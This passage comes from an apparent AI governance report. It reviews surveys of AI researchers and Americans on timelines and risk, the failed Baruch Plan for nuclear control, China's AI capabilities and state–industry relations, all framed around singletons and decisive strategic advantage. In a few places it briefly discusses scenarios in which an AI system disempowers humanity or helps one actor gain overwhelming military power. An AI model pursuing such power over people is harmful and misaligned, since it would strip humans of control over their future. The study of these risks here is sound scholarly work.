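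Each researcher gave three points on a timeline, for example the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average chance reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. An average can hide strong disagreement. It would also be 50% if half the researchers were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2061 and the other half were certain that it wouldn't. The 50% date was 30 years away for researchers with first degrees from Asia and 74 years away for those with first degrees from North America. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers.

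The researchers also considered an idea behind many singleton scenarios, that AI might improve explosively once it matched people. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI. Half thought the argument for such an explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. So in 2016 most didn't expect a sudden jump that could give one developer a decisive strategic advantage, but many thought it possible.

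The researchers surveyed were mildly optimistic about the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median researcher gave it a 45% chance of being good or extremely good for humanity, a 10% chance of being bad and a 5% chance of being extremely bad (for example, causing human extinction). About half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks. After reading an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI, 70% thought it raised a problem that was at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

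### How wording changed the forecasts

A smaller group answered a question about "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation shouldn't come later than HLMI. Yet the average forecast for full automation reached 50% only after 122 years, 77 years later than for HLMI. Researchers also expected the automation of AI research to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied, even though HLMI would by definition be better than humans at that job too.

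Grace and colleagues assigned questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the wording probably caused most of the gap. They found a smaller effect within the HLMI question. Some people named the year by which the chance of HLMI would reach a given percentage, while others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both formats describe the same curve, but they estimated by regression that people who named years gave dates almost 30% sooner, an effect that was only just statistically significant. Since earlier research on forecasting gave no clear reason to prefer either format, they averaged the two.

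The survey is therefore good evidence that many machine learning researchers took HLMI seriously in 2016, but it doesn't reliably indicate when HLMI will arrive. A government relying on one wording of the question would have expected about three times as long to prepare as one relying on the other.

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) kept almost all the original questions. So did the October 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

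| Answers collected | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between the first and last rounds. Some of the drop in 2023 might come from a change in the sample, because AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. But it used six venues again in 2024, and the expected date still moved five years closer. The gap between the two wordings has narrowed since 2022 but remains very large.

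### Who answers, and what their worry implies

Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 responded, compared with 21% in 2016. The low response rate matters most for the questions about risk, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) made this objection to the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate.

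The 2016 team had tried to prevent the problem by leaving the survey's subject out of the invitation. They also looked up public information about a sample of nonrespondents, who had more citations on average than respondents (4,528 compared with 2,741) and had been in the field longer (11.1 years compared with 8.6). The team called these differences small, and they probably did little to distort the HLMI dates, because neither citations nor years in the field predicted the dates people gave. But the team could not compare how worried the two groups were about AI, because that information isn't public.

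In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If only 20% of those who didn't respond would have said the same, the figure for everyone invited would be about 23%. The sample probably also underrepresents people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

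The mean answer to the main version of this question was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Portfolio points out that these estimates cover more than extinction. A machine singleton that kept humans alive but permanently took away their power would also count.

In the 2023 round of the survey, more than half of respondents thought that several scenarios, including authoritarian control, warranted at least substantial concern. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing risks should have higher priority, but they were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. High estimates of risk therefore don't show that researchers would support a body with the power to slow AI down.

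Opinion on this may have shifted since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online in October 2026, and that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* apparently describes the same survey, and reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping development. With so few respondents, chance alone could move such a figure by about ten percentage points in either direction.

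### American opinion in 2018

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults, which the polling firm YouGov ran between 6 and 14 June 2018. YouGov draws on people who have signed up to take surveys, so its survey has no equivalent to the 21% response rate in the survey of AI researchers. YouGov weighted the answers to match the adult population.

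After reading a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it. The rest were neutral or didn't know. Support was higher among men, college graduates, people with high incomes and people with some programming experience. Among college graduates, 57% supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with no more than a high school education. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic.

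Far more people agreed that AI needs careful management. The figure was 82%, close to the European Union average of 88% in a 2017 survey. Agreeing with this costs nothing, however, and it leaves open who should do the managing. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about particular organisations, confidence was much lower:

- About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to develop AI in the public interest.
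- For managing AI, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies in general, but only 26% had it in the federal government.
- Facebook came last on both questions, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it at all to develop AI.

Americans in 2018 wanted somebody to control AI, but no organisation had the confidence of a majority to manage it. The governments that would have to sign a treaty were among the less trusted organisations.

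Respondents also rated governance problems, with each person seeing five of 13. Surveillance that violates civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks and data privacy rated highest. An arms race between the United States and China came in a middle group. A critical failure of AI systems that killed at least a tenth of humanity ranked below AI systems that go against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe infer that respondents gave less weight to events they thought unlikely, not that they considered the deaths of hundreds of millions of people the lesser harm. A ranking like this can show which problems voters will press governments to solve, but it is a poor guide to how bad each problem would be.

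The survey's probabilities are even harder to interpret. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. The definition was easier to meet than the one AI researchers had seen, since machines only had to outperform the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Respondents may also have favoured answers near the middle of the scale. Zhang and Dafoe warn against taking the answers about 15 global risks literally. Read that way, and treated as independent, they imply that about eight of the risks would occur within ten years, each seriously affecting at least a tenth of the world's population.

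People were less keen on high-level machine intelligence than on AI in general, with 31% in favour of developing it and 27% against. About a third expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it would be extremely bad and might cause human extinction.

### Messages about an arms race

The same survey contained an experiment on whether a short message could change what people wanted their government to do about China. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an online chapter of the report, describes it in detail. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some people then read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles, which Zhang and Dafoe assigned at random:

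- **Nationalist:** The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- **Risks of a race:** The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

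Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was for the United States to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was for it to work hard at cooperating with China, for example through joint research or common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for one predicted almost nothing about support for the other. The public may support a treaty while also supporting military spending that makes the other side doubt it.

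Only the article about the risks of a race had a clear effect. It reduced support for military investment without clearly increasing support for cooperation. The chapter gives the reduction as 27%, but the report's summary says support fell "slightly", so the figure shouldn't be taken to mean that 27 in every 100 people changed their minds. People who read this article were also more likely to treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that campaigners need to explain the trade-off, and suggest testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos.

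One experiment is weak support for that advice. The articles citing Musk and Hawking both warned of a catastrophic war, but only the Musk article had an effect, and either the speaker or the argument could explain the difference. Testing three articles on two policies also allowed six possible effects, so one was more likely to appear by chance. All participants had read that a race was under way, so the experiment can't show what they would have thought without that idea. They answered soon after reading, so nobody knows whether even the small effect lasted.

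On average, respondents saw a 48% chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI systems follow human values, and a 40% chance that they could cooperate on preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties.

### Newer polls on the race with China

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 52% of Americans who rated China's AI research called it above average or the best in the world, and 46% of those who rated American research said the same of it. By July 2026, three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Some of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, since Pew asked people to compare the two countries directly and Zhang and Dafoe didn't.

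People who think their country is behind may want it to catch up. Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports on a survey by RAND, an American research organisation.

But Americans also seem willing to slow down. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83% favoured regulating or slowing AI development, and 65% said American companies should pace themselves even if China didn't agree to do so. Such unilateral restraint is harder to accept than the mutual cooperation in the 2018 question. Because the polls used different questions and samples, they can't show how many people want both leadership and restraint. They do suggest that the 2018 result, weak support for two policies that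 may conflict, wasn't unique to one survey. A president could cite majority support for either a race or a pause, depending on the question.

People's behavior may also differ from what they tell pollsters. RAND notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults report using TikTok despite repeated calls to ban it on security grounds.

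### Whom machine learning researchers trust

AI researchers have a different kind of influence from voters, because governments and companies can't build advanced AI without them. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had papers at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML in 2018, along with some who had taken part in the 2016 survey. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of the 3,030 people they contacted (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

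The question about trust was closely related to the singleton problem. Researchers had to suppose that an organisation was in a position to strongly shape advanced AI, then rate how much they trusted it to do so in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, such as the physics laboratory CERN, scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74.

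The American public had given the United Nations only 1.06. It rated the US military higher than researchers working in the United States did, at 1.56 compared with 0.73. So an international body would start with more goodwill among AI researchers than among the American public, and a national military project with less. The comparison is inexact because the public had rated its confidence in each organisation to develop or manage AI, without first supposing that the organisation had the power to shape the technology.

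That supposition also limits what the scores mean. Someone may trust the United Nations to use power well and still think it will never have any, or that it would be useless at enforcing a ban. The list also didn't include a new world authority with the supremacy of a singleton. CERN does research and can't overrule a government, so trust in it is weak evidence of whether physicists' habits of cooperation would survive in an organisation that could.

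Trust also varied with where researchers had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in the United States trusted the Chinese government, military and technology companies significantly less than those who had studied in China. Researchers who had studied in China also gave Western companies higher scores. An authority based in either country would therefore face more suspicion from some of the people it needed than from others.

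Researchers and the public also disagreed about how important it is to manage the risks of competition between the United States and China. On a scale from 0 to 3, the public rated its importance at 2.52 and researchers at 1.77, the researchers' lowest score for any of the 13 problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that technology companies and governments could manage them. If so, their low score reflects pessimism like Bostrom's about separate powers more than complacency.

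### What researchers said they would refuse to do

In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, compared with about half in 2016. Some of the increase may be due to a change in how the surveys defined safety research. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing risks instead of improving capabilities. The 2019 definition included making systems more robust and better at doing what their operators intended, which is easier for engineers to support.

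Respondents supported openness in publishing, but with reservations. When work might cause harm, 59% thought research institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing it beforehand. While 84% thought researchers should always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they should always share the trained model. Bostrom had argued that secrecy favours large organisations when progress depends on ideas. The norms of 2019 kept ideas public but left more room for withholding trained models, so they helped rivals with plenty of computing power more than rivals without it.

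Lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, drew the strongest opposition, with 58% strongly opposed to other researchers working on them, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

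Those answers are about a hypothetical decision, and researchers who resign give up a salary. There is some evidence that protest can work. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But signing a petition with thousands of colleagues is much safer than resigning, and a government could take its contract to another company. Researchers could make it harder for one state to gain a decisive strategic advantage through a military project, but only if enough of them refused to work on it and nobody equally skilled replaced them.

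The 2019 sample may also overstate researchers' willingness to object. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, where few would have to decide whether to object, and the sampling method may have missed industry researchers who work on products and seldom publish. Refusal would matter most among staff at the leading companies, whom the later AI Impacts surveys probably also undercount.

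Zhang and Dafoe's survey of Americans leaves out even more of the people an international agreement would affect, since only about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. They were still planning to survey Chinese respondents when they published their results in 2019. Even a survey of both countries would measure what citizens would tolerate, not what officials in Washington and Beijing would give up in a negotiation.

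## Case studies of nuclear control, China and earlier strategic technologies

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. The American and Soviet governments had to decide what they would give up in a negotiation, which surveys can't show. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the offer and its failure, concentrating on 1943 to 1951. Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case partly because influential people in a state with a monopoly on a powerful technology seriously considered giving it up, which is rare. The case is also the closest historical test of whether states would create something like a singleton by agreement.

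### One authority for atomic energy

Scientists proposed international control before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a serious crime. The same year, two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing basic science and setting up international inspections.

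The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 went much further. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, led the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting. They assumed that inspectors alone couldn't stop a state from secretly making weapons, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and would research both weapons and peaceful uses. States could still run power stations with fuel from the authority. Dafoe's 2018 agenda named its strongest model of control after this body.

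The drafters also planned for the possibility that the authority would collapse. They wanted its facilities spread across several countries so that no state would be left with all of them. This authority was supposed to be acceptable to states because they could survive its end, unlike a singleton, which nobody could bring down.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Williams (2005) quotes the speech of 14 June 1946 in which Baruch told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning between the living and the dead. Baruch had made several changes to the plan:

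- No member of the Security Council could use its veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
- The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable.
- Private companies would do the mining and refining.

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the original report relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch's version therefore resembled a singleton more in its enforcement powers, but less in what the authority would own.

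The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

### Why a radical plan got a hearing

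No other weapon prompted such far-reaching proposals in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe think several circumstances helped. Many people had just lived through a war that made ordinary politics look like a failure, and they expected the next major war to be atomic and to kill millions. Governments were already setting up new international organisations. The atomic scientists, whom the public admired, also campaigned for control in the press and in Washington.

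The report's sponsors also appealed to different groups. Acheson had the support of much of the State Department, Lilienthal was a prominent liberal, and Oppenheimer brought the support of scientists. Secretary of State James Byrnes had earlier tried to establish international control without involving some powerful members of Congress, who then undermined the effort.

But officials often supported international control for reasons that had little to do with wanting it. Byrnes set up the Acheson-Lilienthal committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside his own department. Some officials hoped negotiations would please the public and that the Soviet Union would take the blame if they failed. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to further concessions because they expected the country to dominate atomic weapons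 for decades.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his mind several times. In July 1945 he wanted to make political reform in the Soviet Union a condition of cooperation. By September he was proposing that the Soviets give up atomic development in return for peaceful technology and a promise not to use the bomb. He was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of idealistic policies look for officials who are leaving office and have little to lose. Their only other example is Byrnes, so the evidence for this advice is limited.

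The American public was inconsistent too. In September 1945 about 70% didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. Zhang and Dafoe found a similar tension in American views on AI in 2018.

A government can therefore adopt a plan for giving up control even if many of its officials would be content to see the plan fail. A state's proposal for a world authority for AI would, on its own, be weak evidence that the state meant to obey one.

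### Why the governments didn't agree

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that there were more causes than were needed to prevent an agreement. One cause was that a transfer of control has to happen in stages, and each stage helps one side more than the other. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared Baruch's plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

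Inspections created another problem. The United States needed enough information to be sure the Soviets weren't secretly building bombs, but the same information would have helped American planners choose targets. Foreign inspectors might also have weakened the Soviet regime. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have reassured the United States without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

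Neither government wanted an agreement very much. American officials thought they needed the bomb because they had too few troops to defend Europe, and many were confident of staying ahead. Stalin committed himself to building his own bomb after August 1945. He opposed foreign inspections and doesn't seem to have feared an arms race. It therefore isn't clear that both leaders preferred mutual restraint to a race, as they would in a textbook coordination problem.

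One of the fiercest arguments was over the Security Council veto, which Baruch insisted on abolishing. Acheson and others saw that the issue had little strategic importance. If a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, regardless of the Council's rules. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he found it hard to compromise.

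The report also had technical flaws. It proposed to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, so that states could use the fuel for power but not easily for weapons. The division between safe activities, which states could keep, and dangerous ones, which the authority would run, depended heavily on this idea, but other scientists soon criticised it and it didn't work out.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement. They think one would have required a radically different situation, such as equal military power, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, or leaders who were far more worried about the long term. *Cold War to Code War*, an article by the campaign group ControlAI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That reluctance was part of the problem, but even a state willing to obey a neutral authority would have had reason to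 worry that a rival might attack before the authority was ready.

The arms race that followed supports Bostrom's view that coordination failures can be extremely dangerous. The number of American and Soviet warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. But the case also suggests that a singleton would be hard to create by consent, because the distrust that made a common authority attractive also stopped the two powers from creating one.

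Weaker institutions with narrower roles, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, did better. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for superintelligence than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record somewhat supports this, though partial measures didn't prevent the two superpowers from building enormous arsenals.

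### A monopoly that didn't become dominance

The other way to create a world authority was by force. The United States was the only atomic power from 1945 to 1949, and several generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on their nuclear facilities. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, despite his pacifist sympathies, also called for the United States to threaten war.

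The American advantage was much smaller than it looked. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs for attacks on 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. It had 13 by the end of 1947 and 50 by 1948. Planners also didn't know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by occupying much of Europe. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home.

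Officials also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, but they did it in four. Groves believed the United States and its allies could buy up most of the world's good uranium, but he kept this effort secret, and secrecy rules prevented experts who disagreed with his forecast from saying so. The Soviet Union was poor but could afford a bomb. Its economy in 1946 was about 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, a comparison that Zaidi and Dafoe credit in a footnote to the researcher Carl Shulman.

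(Zaidi and Dafoe also write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. This must be a mistake, because Truman left office in January 1953 and the test took place in August.)

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons but didn't turn it into lasting dominance. Besides the technology, a leader needs to know how far ahead it is, have enough weapons, and be willing to accept the consequences of using them. This counts against any theory in which a lead automatically turns into control, but it doesn't rule out Bostrom's scenario. A superintelligent system might find the targets, build enough weapons and predict how fast rivals would catch up, none of which American planners could do.

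### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear weapons and AI would make AI harder to control. Governments ran nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead AI development and already make money from it. AI research is also more public, and the barriers to entry are lower. The atomic bomb had destroyed two cities before negotiations over its control began, but AI may cause no comparable disaster before governments have to act. AI's accident risks are also harder to understand and probably harder to manage.

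Trained AI models are harder to control than bomb material because anyone who steals one can copy it as often as they like. A state that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which it can't copy, and other countries can detect a nuclear test from abroad. An authority might still be able to monitor the chips and electricity that companies need to train the largest models, but both also have many ordinary uses.

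Zaidi and Dafoe also note that once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more weapons bring it little extra benefit, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. This difference bears directly on singletons, because countries might have less reason to stop racing for AI, and a leader might have more chance of turning a small advantage into a large one.

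Other differences are more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had. They also thought these powers' interests conflicted less, though that was debatable even then.

They warn that their study is, to some extent, a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. So they put less weight on the plan's failure than on how people formed beliefs and made decisions. This is sensible, but it leaves their nine lessons unevenly supported. They have plenty of evidence that secrecy damaged American decisions in the 1940s, but much less about how much it would do so elsewhere. They also have far better sources on the United States than on the Soviet Union.

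The choice of case also affects the answer. The Baruch Plan is a good match for a proposal to put AI under one authority, but a researcher who began with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 would probably be more optimistic about treaties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* drew a more modest lesson from the plan's failure, presenting it as useful preparation for the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the superpowers wanted to limit their weapons but had no plan to hand them over.

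### China's plans and its position

In the nuclear case, bad information about a rival distorted American policy for years. Jeffrey Ding wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) at FHI to give English-speaking readers better information about another rival, China. He used his own translations of Chinese policy texts, statistics on AI industries, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions.

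In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI. Its targets included a core AI industry with an annual output of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, by 2030. Ding shows that local governments and companies were already making AI plans by then, although many Western observers treated the national plan as the beginning of China's AI strategy. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Two professors who advised on the national plan said the turning point for officials was a "Sputnik moment" in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

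Ding also disputes the idea that China's AI effort is a single project directed from the top. Ministries, local governments, universities and private companies all had their own interests, although the central government sought more influence over large technology firms, for instance by setting up Communist Party committees inside them. He also finds that some Chinese writers took AI safety seriously. A book by the research institute of the internet company Tencent called for "strong regulations", though other leaders in the field dismissed such calls.

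The last misconception was that China was winning an AI arms race. Ding built an AI Potential Index that estimates each country's share of the world's AI capabilities. It gives equal weight to four drivers of progress:

| Driver | What Ding measured | China (% of world) | United States (% of world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
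| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment; start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | **Average of the four** | **17** | **33** |

A score of 100 would mean that one country completely controlled AI technology, which is roughly what some singleton scenarios require. In 2018 neither country was close, and the two together had only half of the total.

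Ding calls the index a first attempt, and some of its inputs are crude. The number of phone users is a poor measure of useful data. China's share of start-up funding jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and using the earlier figure would cut its overall score from 17 to 14. But the ranking is fairly robust. Some people argued that China would win because data mattered most, so Ding calculated how heavily data would have to be weighted for the two countries to score equally. He says it would need over four times the weight of each other driver, but his figures imply a little over five times.

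Ding's data are now about nine years old. In 2026 American companies still make the most capable models, while Chinese companies make the strongest models that anyone can download and run. This comparison of finished products can't update Ding's scores, which measured inputs such as chips and researchers. It also differs from public opinion, since far more Americans told Pew that China was ahead than said the United States was. The American lead has lasted, but it hasn't let the United States control what China can build.

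Ding also points out that the two countries' industries depended on each other. China bought American chips, researchers in both countries wrote papers together, and foreign shareholders owned large parts of Tencent and Alibaba. These links, which race models usually leave out, gave each country some power to hurt the other and gave companies on both sides a reason to oppose a complete break.

### States, companies and researchers

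Phrases such as "the American lead" are also misleading because the American government doesn't own the leading AI companies. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, examines the politics between governments, companies and researchers. It focuses on what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, could create vast economic value, and could substantially affect national security.

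She proposes that such technologies go through three phases: emergence and promise, commercialisation and proliferation, and consolidation and contestation. In each phase, the three groups have goals, resources and constraints that bring them together or set them against each other. The government relies on companies for the best technology, and both invest in research and in keeping the industry healthy. As the technology matures, the government tries to stop knowledge, skilled people and products from reaching foreign adversaries through companies and researchers. Companies may also face protests from the public and researchers over military work.

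Leung tests this model on three technologies developed in the United States:

| Technology | Emergence | Commercialisation | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |

She finds the model fits much, but not all, of this history. She places AI in its emergence phase from 1956 to 2012 and in its commercial phase from 2013. The next step would be tighter government control, and she predicts more legislation, more pressure on companies to serve national security, and more export controls. She also expects AI companies to divide into those that willingly work with the government and those that refuse on ethical grounds.

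Leung's prediction about export controls has held up well. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it later tightened the rules. She was writing when many people thought technology companies had become too powerful to regulate, so the prediction was a real test of her view.

She also predicted that researchers would lose influence, even though Google employees had recently helped end their company's work on Project Maven. If she is right, the many AI researchers who said in 2019 that they would resign over autonomous weapons may have less power than they thought. Google provided some evidence for this in February 2025, when it dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. But that is only one company's decision, and scarce specialists may keep more bargaining power in AI than they had in aerospace.

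The model is better at predicting the direction of change than its timing. The emergence phase lasted 34 years in aerospace and about ten in cryptography, so a prediction based on these cases of when the state would take control of AI could be wrong by decades. All three technologies also turned out to be very important, and all three histories are American. Ding's account of party committees inside Chinese companies suggests that the balance between the state and private firms may be quite different in China.

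Even so, the thesis complicates the idea of a single leading actor. A company might build the most powerful AI but depend on a government with the legal authority to restrict its exports, while that government might lack the staff to build or even understand the system. Neither could easily gain a decisive strategic advantage from the AI without the other, unless the AI itself made their cooperation unnecessary.

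### What makes a technology strategic

Governments often call a technology strategic when they want to spend money on it or keep it from rivals. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (*Security Studies*, 2021), Ding and Dafoe define the word more exactly. They argue that an asset deserves attention from the highest levels of the state when it meets three conditions. It must be important to the country's wealth or security. It must have externalities, which are effects that private buyers and sellers, or a single military agency, wouldn't fully take into account. Those effects must also be rivalrous, meaning that one country's gain matters to its position against others.

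Ding and Dafoe multiply these factors together, so an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Grain is essential, for example, but a government has little reason to treat it as strategic if markets supply it reliably.

They describe three ways in which an asset can become strategic:

- **Cumulative:** High costs of entry and early success make it hard for others to catch up, as with jet engines.
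- **Infrastructure:** The technology improves many other industries or military activities, as electricity did.
- **Dependency:** A country relies on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, as many countries do for oil.

AI may involve all of these, and they support different policies. A government worried about dependency might build its own chip factories. One mainly concerned with infrastructure should help hospitals, factories and schools use AI well, even if foreigners invented the best systems. Only the cumulative logic closely resembles the singleton story, in which an early lead makes it easier to get further ahead. Calling AI strategic therefore doesn't show that an early leader will keep its lead.

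Ding developed the infrastructure argument in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that for general-purpose technologies, diffusion, or how widely a country's economy adopts them, matters more to the country's rise than dominating the most innovative new industries, which is the explanation many scholars favor. Diffusion usually takes decades and depends on a large supply of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

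Ding's main cases are three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain benefited from having many people who could build and adapt machinery. In the second, Germany was a leader in chemicals, but the United States spread new manufacturing methods across far more of its economy. In the third, Japan excelled in electronics from the 1970s, and many Americans feared it would overtake them. It didn't, partly, Ding argues, because the United States was more successful at spreading computing through its economy.

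If AI follows this pattern, a country that builds the first very powerful system may gain much less than it expects. Rivals could copy the technology or use it more effectively before the inventor had transformed its own economy. This weakens the case for a desperate race to be first. But a country that is unusually good at adoption could still stay ahead for a long time, as Britain and the United States did without ever gaining the supremacy of a singleton.

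Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI could break the pattern. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to use them. An AI system that could do an engineer's job might install and adapt itself, and companies can deliver it over the internet without building new factories. It might also speed up AI research, which could extend the inventor's lead before diffusion did much to reduce it.

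Ding's book is about long-term economic growth, while a decisive strategic advantage might require only one overwhelming military capability for a short time. A country that could disable every rival's weapons wouldn't need to wait for its hospitals and factories to adopt AI. None of the cases here includes a lead that large, so they can't show whether anyone would use it, or whether rivals would detect it in time to respond.

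## Proposals for institutions, standards and benefit sharing

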